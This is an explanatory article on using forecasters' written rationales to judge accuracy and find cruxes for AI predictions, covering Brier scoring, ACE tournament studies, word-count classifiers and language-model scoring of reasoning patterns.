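# Using forecasters' written reasoning to find cruxes and weight AI predictions

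## What is a forecasting rationale, and how is a forecast scored?

A forecasting rationale is a forecaster's written explanation of why they chose a particular probability. Most rationales come from forecasting tournaments and prediction websites, where people assign probabilities to future events and can add a few lines about their thinking. Researchers hope to use this text in two ways. If forecasters' good judgment shows in their writing, a reader could work out whose forecasts to trust before anyone knows the outcome. And if two people give the same event probabilities of 5% and 50%, their rationales might show what they disagree about.

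Both hopes matter for predictions about artificial intelligence because forecasters disagree greatly about when AI will match human abilities and how dangerous it will be, and many of these questions will stay open for decades. But most of the evidence on accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that closed within weeks or months.

### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, organisers post questions about future events, contestants answer with probabilities, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. This only works if the questions and answers are precise. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that a claim that something "might happen" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "might" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. Vague words can also mislead decision-makers. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk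 Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells a story from 1961, when the US joint chiefs of staff gave the planned invasion of Cuba roughly a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds than that.

Most research on rationales draws on Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a forecasting tournament funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university teams competed to find the best ways to get forecasts from a crowd and combine them. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The questions covered topics such as oil prices, whether Greece would leave the eurozone, and who would become president of Russia in 2012.

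The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year by a wide margin. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts. The data have been public since IARPA (2017) announced their release, which is partly why so many later studies use them.

The word "superforecaster" also comes from this project. At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues found that these forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year, although some experts had expected them to fall back towards the average on the theory that they had mostly been lucky. This is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how much of their later success came from their own ability and how much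 came from working in a strong team and being called superforecasters.

### What a rationale looks like

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an ordinary example from ACE. The question was whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. A meeting counted only if representatives of all six governments attended at the same time and it was officially described as a resumption of the talks. (The question also had a condition about US military command in South Korea, which doesn't matter here.) On 20 December 2013, with less than two weeks left, one forecaster answered 2%.

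The rationale is two sentences long. The first is "Time is rapidly running [out] to actually have the talks." In the second, the forecaster says that the US keeps making nuclear weapons part of the discussion and that "Kim has not signaled willingness to do that yet."

This rationale is 33 words long, close to the median of 35 in the set of 55,463 that Karvetski and colleagues analysed after excluding those under ten words. The exclusion made sense because ACE encouraged rationales without requiring them, and many people picked a stock phrase from a menu. "Affirming prior forecast" appears more than 37,000 times, and the ten most common short phrases account for about 175,000 of the 424,764 rationales in the full dataset.

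A rationale is also an imperfect record of how the forecaster thought. Forecasters leave out things they can't put into words or don't have time to type, and they may decide on a number first and find reasons afterwards. A correlation between a certain kind of text and accuracy is therefore only indirect evidence that a certain kind of thinking goes with accuracy.

Research on these texts often distinguishes the inside view from the outside view. Someone taking the inside view reasons from the details of the case at hand, while someone taking the outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s Kahneman was writing a school textbook with a team in Israel, and asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers centred on two years.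 Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert what had happened to other teams at the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years to finish the book.

The two-year estimate was an inside view, based on how many chapters the team had written and how long they had taken. The expert's answer was an outside view, based on other teams. Those teams are the comparison class, and their 40% failure rate is a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases. Kahneman admits that the outside view came so close to the true figure by luck, and claims only that it tends to be roughly right.

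The North Korea rationale uses only the inside view. It mentions the calendar and one leader's position, but not how often stalled negotiations restart in any given two weeks. In this case the inside and outside views probably both lead to a very low number. They differ more when the event has few or no precedents. Mellers and colleagues give war with North Korea as an example of a risk that may have no comparison class, and note the reply that every event is unique in some way, so the answer depends on how one defines the class. Forecasts about AI have the same problem, since machines have never taken over most human work.

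### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

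Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score in meteorology for rain forecasts, and added the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain". That version runs from 0 to 2, and on a yes-or-no question it is exactly double the formula above. Some authors also flip the sign so that higher is better, so published Brier scores are not always directly comparable.

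Brier wanted a score that nobody could game, and a little algebra shows why this one works. Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster says q. The expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to:

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't control the first part, which comes from the event's own uncertainty. The second part is the penalty for being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. So someone who bluffs with 0% and 100% "is fooling nobody but himself", as Brier put it, and a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report exactly what they believe.

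This stops being true when only the winner gets a prize. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a contestant in second or third place near the end then has a reason to make wild forecasts in the hope of winning.

Other scores also reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. The best known is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its drawback is that a forecast of 0% for an event that happens scores minus infinity, and people do enter 0% and 100%. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), an early study of forecasters' writing, uses the Brier score because there are many ways to adjust such forecasts for the log score, and it is hard to justify one over another.

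### Scoring one forecast and scoring one forecaster

A Brier score alone is weak evidence of skill, because some questions are easier than others. Almost anyone can score close to zero on whether a stable government will survive the week. Researchers therefore compare forecasters who answered the same question, at two levels.

Forecast-level accuracy is how good a single forecast was. Karvetski and colleagues measure it by comparing each forecast with the median of the 11 forecasts other people made just before it. Suppose a forecaster says 80%, the crowd's median is 60%, and the event happens. The forecaster scores 0.04 and the crowd scores 0.16, so the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.12. If the event hadn't happened, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.36, and the forecaster would have lost by 0.28. On average, the forecaster scores better than the crowd only if the true probability is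 above 70%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. In the ACE data, 43% of forecasts with rationales beat the crowd, 48% did worse and the rest tied.

Forecaster-level accuracy is one person's average accuracy over many questions. The researchers score each person on every day that a question is open, so that people get credit for updating well. They compare the result with everyone else's on the same question, then average over a whole season. The main analysis at this level included only people with a proper rationale on at least ten questions.

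### Why one outcome says so little

Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 10% still happen one time in ten, so luck can easily outweigh skill on any one question. If an event has a true probability of 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 20%, the first gets the better score nine times out of ten, 0.01 against 0.04. But when the event does happen, the first forecaster scores worse, 0.81 against 0.64. On average, forecasting the true probability improves the score by only 0.01 per question.

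MacKay calculates how many questions it takes to tell a better forecaster from a worse one. In the example, every event is a fair coin flip, and one forecaster is always off by 10 percentage points. This forecaster scores 0.01 worse per question, on average, than a rival who knows the true odds, but luck typically moves their score by 0.1 on each question. Averaging divides the effect of luck by the square root of the number of questions, so it takes 100 questions to reduce it to 0.01. The worse forecaster still comes out ahead 16% of the time after 100 questions, and about 2% of the time after 400.

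Having many contestants makes the problem worse, because someone is bound to get lucky. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of about 100 questions and found that the winner is often not among the most accurate entrants.

Studies of rationales mostly report correlations between some feature of the text and accuracy. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so a correlation of .2 explains 4% of the variance in accuracy, and a correlation of .5 explains 25%. Correlations are usually much larger at the forecaster level than at the forecast level. Karvetski and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which removes much of the noise from individual outcomes.

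Suppose, for illustration, that skill accounts for 4% of the variation in scores on single forecasts and luck for 96%. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate with those scores at only .2. Averaging each person's scores over 25 questions reduces the variance from luck from 96 to about 3.8, while the variance from skill stays at 4. The same measure would then explain about half of the variation in the averaged scores, and its correlation with them would be roughly .7.

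So a measure can be fairly good even if its correlation at the forecast level is small. Readers are probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake of assuming that a correlation of .5 across forecasters, each judged on many rationales, lets them tell from a single rationale whether to believe it.

### Why this matters for AI

The normal way to find out which forecasters to trust is to wait for the outcomes of many forecasts and score them. Nobody can do that for the largest questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 generalist forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk AI poses to humanity over the next century. Most of them won't live long enough to see their forecasts finally scored, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score them.

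Even a final score would be weak evidence of who forecast better. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, and no catastrophe happens. The first gave a 99% chance to what happened and the second gave it 90%, so the outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second. Forecasters can build a track record on AI questions that resolve sooner, but it is unclear how far skill at predicting next year carries over to predicting 2070.

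Researchers can still check the reasoning for signs of good judgment. Karvetski and colleagues do this by using a language model to check rationales for sixty reasoning patterns called Explanation Quality Markers. Researchers can also search the reasoning for cruxes. LessWrong's *Double Crux* explains the idea with two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe to swim in. One thinks there are crocodiles in it and the other doesn't, and either would change their mind about swimming if they changed their mind about the crocodiles. In forecasting, a crux is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast on a larger question, and there are formal measures of how much a crux is worth. A good crux for AI would resolve in a few years and change people's forecasts about the end of the century.

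Forecasting platforms are not built for any of this, and some forecasters complain that the platforms don't preserve the reasoning behind forecasts. A site publishes the crowd's median, perhaps above a long list of comments of very mixed quality. A reader who sees "10%" can't tell which facts or base rates are behind it, or what would change it. Tournaments add to the problem because organisers ask dozens of questions to reduce the effect of luck on scores. A contestant who wants to win does better by giving each question a quick, sensible number than by spending a week on the most important one.

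A forecast doesn't always need a rationale. Rationales take time to write, and few people want one from a weather forecaster, whose track record they can check. Even without a track record, bare numbers can be useful because they show when opinion has shifted and where people disagree. But they give no reason to believe one side over the other. On a question about AI in 2070, there is no track record to consult, so readers must rely mostly on the rationale.

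## What did the first text studies find about accurate forecasters?

Before large language models, researchers looked for signs of good judgment in rationales mostly by counting words. They found that, on average over many rationales, accurate forecasters on geopolitical questions tend to write more, refer to more past cases and discuss more opposing arguments.

### Integrative complexity

This research grew out of Tetlock's work on political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, first published in 2005), Tetlock compared experts' predictions with those of well-informed laypeople and with simple extrapolations from current trends. Tetlock also asked the experts how they had reached their answers, as Lehrer explains when introducing an interview with him.

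Most of the questions in *Expert Political Judgment* had three possible outcomes. According to Collins, the experts did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a 33% chance, and those with more experience or more knowledge of the topic were no more accurate than the rest. Thinking style did make a difference. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who know many small things, made better forecasts than those he called hedgehogs, who know one big thing and apply it everywhere. He borrowed both names from Isaiah Berlin.

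Psychologists already had a measure of something similar in text, called integrative complexity. *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992) divides it into differentiation, which means recognising more than one side of an issue, and integration, which means connecting those sides, for example by explaining a trade-off between them. Scores run from 1 to 7. A text that treats the issue as simply right or wrong gets a 1, a text that develops at least two perspectives gets a 3, and a 7 requires an explicit account of complex interactions or trade-offs. The score depends only on the structure of the argument, so a wrong argument can score as high as a right one.

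In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues give two examples of scored rationales from a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster mentions recent short-range launches, writes that North Korea "has no fear when it comes to testing their missiles", and expects another test. This rationale scores 1.5. Another argues that North Korea may feel forgotten and return to the missile tests that got Trump's attention in 2017, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China. This forecaster concludes that a launch is possible but not very likely, and the rationale scores 4.

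People originally did this scoring by hand. Suedfeld and colleagues explain that coders trained for up to two weeks, and qualified once they agreed with an expert 85% of the time or their scores correlated with the expert's at .85. Hand scoring was practical for studies of letters, diaries and speeches, such as Tetlock's (1984) work on US senators, but it is far too slow for tens of thousands of rationales.

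In 2014, Conway and colleagues released AutoIC, a program that automates the scoring by searching for more than 3,500 words and phrases. Every text starts at 1, and "on the other hand" adds two points because people rarely write it without introducing a second perspective. To score above 3, a text must also contain phrases that suggest integration, such as "proportional to". AutoIC's scores correlate with those of human experts at about .82 for whole documents but only .46 for single paragraphs. Most rationales are no longer than a paragraph, so any single rationale's score is unreliable.

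### Which rationales help other people forecast?

*Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) examined how rationales affected their readers. In a geopolitical tournament, forecasters could mark their own rationales as useful to others. Other forecasters saw these as anonymous tips and rated them on a five-point scale before deciding whether to change their own forecasts. The researchers analysed 8,498 tips.

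Highly rated tips changed more forecasts (r = .45), but a tip's rating had almost no correlation with whether those changes improved accuracy (r = .01). Longer tips also got higher ratings (r = .59), but length had almost no correlation with improvement (r = .02). Quotes and numbers were more typical of tips that readers rated highly than of tips that improved their forecasts. The helpful tips had more adverbs and more words like "though" and "whereas", which connect one claim to another.

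Part of the problem is that many improvement scores are noisy because they depend on a single reader changing a single forecast. The researchers therefore tested their model on 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes. Using words, parts of speech and topics, the model predicted improvement with a correlation of .21. That correlation is modest, but it shows that the text contained some useful information besides its length.

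In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) examined discussions within ACE teams. They also tested how much of superforecasters' accuracy came from their teams by comparing people who had just qualified for a superforecaster team with people who had just missed out. The two groups had almost the same records, but an invitation improved the next year's accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the typical spread of scores on a question).

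Superforecaster teams shared the writing more evenly than other teams. Their most active member typically posted three to six times as many comments as the average member, while in other teams the ratio was eight or more on about half of the questions. Horowitz and colleagues also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. In superforecaster teams, forecasts were more accurate when the rationale combined words about teammates with words about evidence or probability. This finding is tentative because one of its two versions was significant only at the 10% level and the pattern didn't appear in ordinary teams. The study is still a reason for caution about superforecasters' writing in general, because some features of that writing may come from working in an active team.

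### The best and worst forecasters on a public website

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* compared accurate and inaccurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The researchers removed rationales that were very short, mostly copied or not in English. They also removed people with fewer than five rationales. This left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people on yes-or-no questions. They adjusted the Brier scores for question difficulty, then compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst.

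The best forecasters averaged 69 words and punctuation marks per rationale, compared with 47 for the worst. They also wrote slightly longer sentences and used harder words, so their rationales scored lower on readability. They used less emotional language, both positive and negative.

For some comparisons, the researchers used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts how many of a text's words belong to categories in a dictionary. It counts "maybe" and "perhaps" as tentative, for example, and "ago" as focused on the past. The best forecasters used more tentative words and more words about the past, and fewer about the present and future. They also quoted outside sources more often. Except for length, the researchers report only the direction and statistical significance of these differences, so some may be small.

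They then trained several models to identify the better forecasters from text alone. With the top 500 and bottom 500 forecasters, a neural network called BERT was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A much simpler model that used only single words and pairs of words reached 69.2%. BERT's accuracy fell to 65.1% with the top and bottom 1,000, because more of them were close to average.

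In a harder test, the models used only each person's first rationale. Of the 100 people BERT ranked highest, 67 were in the better half of forecasters, compared with 62 when people were ranked by the Brier score of their first forecast. So the text was at least as informative as the score on one forecast, and it was available before the outcome was known. That score is mostly luck, though, so it is an easy standard to match.

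Another problem is that a model could do fairly well by picking out people who usually expect nothing to happen, since most tournament questions about whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline end in "no". In one of the simpler models, the phrases with the most weight included "it seems unlikely", "there is no" and "based on the" as signs of a good forecaster, and "there will be", "he will" and "yes" as signs of a bad one. Some of these may show caution or attention to evidence, but many simply suggest which answer the person favoured. Usually expecting nothing to happen is a useful habit on such questions, but it may not help on others.

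The same researchers also studied financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings, using 16,044 notes on 1,135 companies written by 19 analysts. They compared each analyst's more accurate forecasts with the same analyst's less accurate ones, so differences in skill between analysts could not explain the results. They tested the models on companies and years the models had not seen. BERT classified between 64% and 71% of the forecasts correctly, depending on how many middling forecasts the researchers left out.

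Accurate notes again had more words about the past. But they contained fewer uncertain statements, whereas the better forecasters on Good Judgment Open had made more of them. Both results could be true if skilled people are more cautious in general, but each person is more often right when they feel sure. The more cautious analysts did tend to be more accurate, but the correlation was weak, and 19 people are too few to settle the question. A feature that helps identify good forecasters may therefore not help identify which of their forecasts are accurate.

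### Comparison classes and opposing arguments

Karvetski and colleagues tested more specific ideas about good reasoning in *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?* (2022), published four years before the study of Explanation Quality Markers that Karvetski also led. They expected accurate forecasters to use comparison classes more often and to take opposing arguments more seriously.

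The researchers built their own classifier to detect comparison classes. For each of 100 questions from a 2019 IARPA tournament, they chose one rationale that used a comparison class and one that didn't. Pairing rationales by question kept the model from treating words like "gold" or "crude" as signs of a comparison class just because people often use one for commodity prices. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on how often common words appeared. The most useful words included "year", "last", "average" and "than". The model estimates the probability that a new rationale contains a comparison class. One of the researchers graded 332 other rationales without seeing the model's scores, and the grades correlated with those scores at .52.

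To measure opposing arguments, the researchers used AutoIC, which also scores two kinds of complexity separately. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing conflicting perspectives, and elaborative complexity from adding reasons for the same view. They describe the first as more "howevers" and the second as more "moreovers". They expected only dialectical complexity to correlate positively with accuracy, because forecasters on geopolitical questions are more often overconfident than underconfident, and people who give more reasons for one view tend to be more confident.

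The researchers tested these ideas on two groups. The first was 485 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who wrote 27,507 rationales in the 2019 tournament. The second was the Good Judgment Project's forecasters in ACE, ranging from untrained people working alone to superforecasters, who wrote 69,263 rationales over four years. For both groups, they used only each person's first rationale on each question, averaged that person's text scores, and compared the average with the person's accuracy.

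Among the Mechanical Turk workers, accuracy correlated at .20 with dialectical complexity, .18 with comparison classes, .12 with word count and .11 with elaborative complexity. In ACE, the correlations were .32 for comparison classes and .28 for dialectical complexity. Even the strongest correlation explains only about 10% of the variance in accuracy. The ACE figures also pool people who worked under different conditions. Training and teamwork improved accuracy and changed how people wrote, so part of each ACE correlation may come from those conditions rather than from differences between individuals.

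The classifier predicted accuracy better than forecasters' own reports did. In the fourth year of ACE, forecasters could tick a box to say they had considered a comparison class. Ticking it correlated with accuracy at .15, compared with .33 for the classifier. Some people may have ticked the box without making much use of the comparison class, and others may have used one without calling it that.

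The simpler word categories correlated less consistently with accuracy. Tentative words correlated with accuracy among the Mechanical Turk workers (.17) but hardly at all in ACE (.03), where training made people more accurate but less tentative. Quotes and first-person pronouns correlated with accuracy in ACE, as they had on Good Judgment Open, but not among the Mechanical Turk workers. Karvetski and colleagues suggest that quoting sources may matter less when forecasters can see each other's rationales, because the information spreads quickly.

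They also tested whether the text could show which group a rationale came from. Given one rationale from a superforecaster and one from a trained member of an ordinary team, their model would pick the superforecaster's about 64% of the time. The figure for new rationales would probably be a little lower, because they tested the model on the same rationales they had used to build it.

One way to improve on this is to combine the text with other information. *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer* (Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues, 2024) did so with 1,530 predictions and rationales from a geopolitical contest. The researchers' model used features of the text, the forecasters' psychological traits and ratings from their peers. They report that it predicted which forecasts were likely to be correct with "excellent accuracy" on held-out data. This is encouraging, but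 the result can't be attributed to the text alone. They also found that the model's output could be used to produce highly accurate combined forecasts, but only in a theoretical simulation.

### What word counts miss

None of these methods can analyze an argument's logic. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* includes a rationale about whether Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before October 2019. It begins, "No North Korean leader has stepped foot in Seoul since the partition". This clearly uses the outside view, with a base rate of zero visits in more than sixty years, but it has hardly any of the words that the comparison-class classifier relies on most. A sentence such as "last year was worse than average" has several of them, even if it is irrelevant to the question.

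The classifier also can't distinguish good comparison classes from bad ones. Someone forecasting a coup in a stable democracy could use the rate of coups in military dictatorships and get full credit. AutoIC adds points for "on the other hand" whether the objection that follows is serious or irrelevant. Neither program checks facts or compares the probability with the reasoning. A forecaster could describe an event as very rare and then give it a 60% chance without affecting either score.

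More complexity isn't always better, either. The two-sentence rationale about the North Korea talks considers only one side and would probably score close to 1 for complexity. But with under two weeks left, there was little to say for the other side, and discussing it at length might have pushed the forecast in the wrong direction. Language models can use more of this context, and in the 2026 study their scores predicted accuracy better than these older features did.

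### Effort, education or good reasoning?

Some of these features may just be signs of effort. People who write long rationales probably also read more news and spend more time on their forecasts. A longer text is also more likely to contain any given phrase. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, word count correlated above .70 with both the comparison-class score and the complexity scores.

But length doesn't seem to explain everything. The correlation between comparison classes and accuracy was .18, and between length and accuracy .12. If the correlation between comparison classes and length is taken as .70, the correlation between comparison classes and accuracy among people who write equally long rationales is:

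(.18 − .12 × .70) / √((1 − .12²)(1 − .70²)) ≈ .14

Among people with equal comparison-class scores, the same calculation for length gives almost exactly zero. So in this group, length seems to have predicted accuracy mainly because longer rationales contained more of the language the classifier detects.

Education is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Horowitz and colleagues note that all their ACE participants needed at least a bachelor's degree, yet the correlations were higher in ACE than among the Mechanical Turk workers. They also found no real difference in readability between superforecaster teams and other forecasters, which suggests that difficult prose is not a reliable sign of skill.

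Verbal ability is harder to rule out. Suedfeld and colleagues cite low to moderate correlations between integrative complexity and both verbal fluency and verbal IQ, and warn that people who struggle to express themselves in a language may get invalid scores. Neither Karvetski and colleagues nor *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* adjusted for verbal ability, so a good forecaster writing in a second language could easily look worse than they are. The latter paper also did not check whether its models treat demographic groups differently, and it advises against using them for decisions that could affect people's careers.

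The best evidence on effort comes from an experiment in the fourth year of ACE. The organisers told some forecasters that they would judge them on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, and not on accuracy. The first guideline was to use comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues give the average length and accuracy for each group, with accuracy in standard deviations above or below the average forecaster:

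| Group in year 4 | Words per rationale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 28 | −0.07 |
| Individuals, trained | 46 | 0.01 |
| Individuals, trained and judged on rationales | 62 | 0.00 |
| Teams, trained | 54 | 0.21 |
| Teams, trained and judged on rationales | 73 | 0.18 |
| Superforecaster teams | 83 | 0.39 |

People judged on their rationales wrote much more than other trained forecasters but were no more accurate. This comparison is imperfect because rationales were optional for most forecasters, so those in the other groups who wrote enough to be included may have been unusually keen. In a regression covering all four years, this kind of judging had a small benefit of 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for working in a team. But after adjusting for rationale length, judging and teamwork raised the comparison-class score by the same amount.

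When nobody is grading the text, a mention of past cases is some evidence that the forecaster thought about them. But scores based on such wording can become a less reliable way to decide whom to trust once forecasters know that software searches for "average" and "on the other hand", because they can add both in a few seconds without changing their forecast.

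## How well do language models and human readers judge a rationale?

Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to score rationales on their sixty Explanation Quality Markers (EQMs). On geopolitical questions, these scores predicted accuracy better than older word-counting methods. They also outperformed human readers in three of four comparisons, though in two of those the readers had less information than the model. The scores are more useful for identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones.

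### From sixty patterns to one score

The researchers began by writing a name and a short description for each pattern, and predicting whether it would go with better or worse accuracy. They took some patterns from tournament training materials and earlier studies of rationales, and others from research on cognitive biases and the psychology of language. They later sorted the patterns into six families:

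| Family | Patterns | Example | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and emotion | 11 | Confirmation Bias: gives evidence for a favoured outcome without looking for evidence for others | Worse |
| Analytical reasoning | 13 | Statistical Reasoning: uses past data, such as a base rate | Better |
| Alignment and discipline | 10 | Timing: takes account of how long the question has left | Better |
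| Evidential sourcing | 8 | Authority Based: relies on a statement from an expert | Better |
| Integrative reasoning and framing | 13 | FOG Based: consists mostly of vague generalities | Worse |
| Attitude and uncertainty | 5 | Guessing: admits that the forecast is mainly a guess | Worse |

They predicted that three patterns would have no clear link to accuracy. One was Causal Reasoning, because people easily produce causal explanations, whether or not those explanations lead to accurate forecasts.

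The researchers then gave all sixty descriptions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each rationale, the prompt also contained the question, the rules for resolving it, the date and the forecaster's probability. GPT-4o scored each pattern 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial or mixed evidence, or 2 for clear evidence. It had no keyword lists or worked examples. Scoring all 55,463 rationales cost about $400, or less than a cent each.

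The published example of a prompt contains the two-sentence rationale about the North Korea talks, in which a forecaster answered 2% because time was running out and Kim had not signalled willingness. The researchers don't publish GPT-4o's scores for it, but a person applying the descriptions by hand might score some of the patterns like this:

| Pattern | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | 2 | The first sentence is about the deadline |
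| Forecast and Rationale Align | 2 | The text and the 2% both suggest that talks are very unlikely |
| Inside View | 2 | The forecaster discusses only this case |
| Elaborative Reasoning | 1 | "Also" adds another reason for the same conclusion |
| Extreme Confidence | 1 | The wording is restrained, but 2% is close to certainty |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | There is no base rate or other past data |
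| Dialectical Reasoning | 0 | There is no argument for the other side |

The score for Extreme Confidence is debatable. Someone who saw only the text might give it a 0, and someone who paid more attention to the 2% probability might give it a 2. GPT-4o's input included both, so the probability could affect its scores even for patterns meant to describe the writing.

To turn the separate scores into one, the researchers used a LASSO regression. An ordinary regression gives each pattern a weight, and chooses the weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to the accuracy that forecasters actually achieved. With dozens of patterns, some would get a weight just by coincidence. LASSO reduces this problem by adding a penalty for large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimise:

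Σ (actual accuracy − predicted accuracy)² + λ Σ |β|

The predicted accuracy is a constant plus the sum of each pattern's score multiplied by its weight. LASSO adds a penalty on the weights, and λ sets its size. If a pattern hardly improves the predictions, the penalty for using it outweighs the benefit, so LASSO sets its weight to zero. A pattern with zero weight may still be relevant, because LASSO often keeps only one of two overlapping patterns.

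Before fitting the models, the researchers dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales, including Fermi Breakdown, which means splitting a problem into parts and estimating each one. Of the remaining 50 patterns, 19 got a weight in the model for single forecasts and 20 got one in the model for forecasters.

The model for single forecasts predicts how much a forecast will beat the crowd by, measured in Brier points. Its constant is −0.045, so it predicts that a rationale with average scores on every pattern will lose to the crowd by 0.045. The weight for Forecast and Rationale Align is 0.023 per standard deviation, and the weight for Extreme Confidence is −0.019. If a rationale is one standard deviation below average on alignment, one above average on extreme confidence, and average on everything else, its composite score is:

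−0.045 − 0.023 − 0.019 = −0.087

To test the model on data it had not been fitted to, the researchers divided the 368 questions into five groups. They fitted the weights on four groups, predicted accuracy on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group once. They did the same for forecasters, and used the same procedure to test older text measures, including the comparison-class classifier, AutoIC's complexity scores and the LIWC word categories.

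### Which patterns went with accuracy?

The EQM score correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at .19, compared with .06 for the older methods, and with the accuracy of forecasters at .51, compared with .39. The researchers registered both comparisons before seeing the results.

If scores and accuracy followed a bell curve, someone choosing between two forecasts by score alone would pick the better one about 56% of the time with a correlation of .19, and about 52% with a correlation of .06. Someone choosing between two forecasters would pick the better one about 67% of the time with a correlation of .51, and about 63% with .39. The EQM score is therefore clearly better than the older methods, but it is only a weak guide to the accuracy of any single forecast.

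In both models, the pattern with the largest positive weight was Forecast and Rationale Align. To score well on it, a rationale must favour the same outcome as the probability and express a similar degree of uncertainty. For single forecasts, Extreme Confidence and Confirmation Bias had the largest negative weights. For forecasters, Simplification Bias had the largest negative weight, followed by a mismatch between rationale and forecast and Inside View. Timing and Teaming Agree (agreeing with a teammate) had large positive weights. Teaming Agree may have received part of its weight because only people in teams could do it, and ACE teams were more accurate than people working alone.

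Statistical Reasoning got a weight of only 0.001 in both models. This is surprising because comparison classes were one of the best predictors in the 2022 study. One likely reason is that Statistical Reasoning overlaps with Inside View. A rationale scores high on Inside View when it ignores past cases, so a negative weight on Inside View already rewards forecasters who use them. Forecasters also used past data fairly rarely, with 19% of rationales showing some evidence of Statistical Reasoning, compared with 77% for Causal Reasoning.

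Most of the predictions about individual patterns were right. Of the 36 patterns that correlated significantly with forecasters' accuracy (p < .001), 34 did so in the predicted direction. One exception was Wallowing in Uncertainty (complaining that the situation is too complex to forecast), which correlated weakly with better accuracy (r = .12). Across all 50 patterns, significant or not, 80% matched the predictions.

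A pattern called Inevitable or Impossible had a positive weight and Extreme Confidence had a negative one, although both describe very confident language. This may be because some events really are almost impossible by a question's deadline, and a forecaster who notices this is right to sound certain. Once the model accounts for those cases, the remaining extreme confidence may be mostly overconfidence. The researchers made no prediction about such language because they expected that it could be either justified or overstated.

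### Weak forecasts are easier to spot

The researchers sorted all the forecasts by EQM score and divided them into nine equal groups to find out where the scores were most useful. Forecasts in the lowest group were worse than the crowd's by 0.13 Brier points on average. By the third group, the gap was 0.04. Accuracy hardly changed after that, improving by 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three.

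The pattern for forecasters was similar, but the scores were more useful in the upper groups. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standard deviations within the bottom three groups, 0.12 within the middle three and 0.08 within the top three.

This makes sense given how short the rationales are. A few sentences can show that someone is guessing or has contradicted their own forecast, but rarely that they have found the most important fact or weighed it correctly. A careful forecaster may also write down little of their thinking. An editor with a hundred rationales could reasonably use the scores to pick out the worst ten or so for a second look, but the scores would be much less useful for ranking the other ninety.

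### Do the results depend on the model or the prompt?

The researchers scored all the rationales again with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation fell to .15 for single forecasts and rose to .54 for forecasters. Averaging the two models' scores helped very little. Replacing LASSO with a more flexible prediction method that allowed for interactions between patterns raised the correlation for single forecasts from .19 to .22. The result therefore doesn't depend on one language model or on LASSO.

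The two models agreed less about individual patterns. Across the sixty patterns, their Cohen's kappa was .59, where 0 means two scorers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. Agreement was high for patterns that are easy to identify, such as Statistical Polling, but kappa was below .20 for some others.

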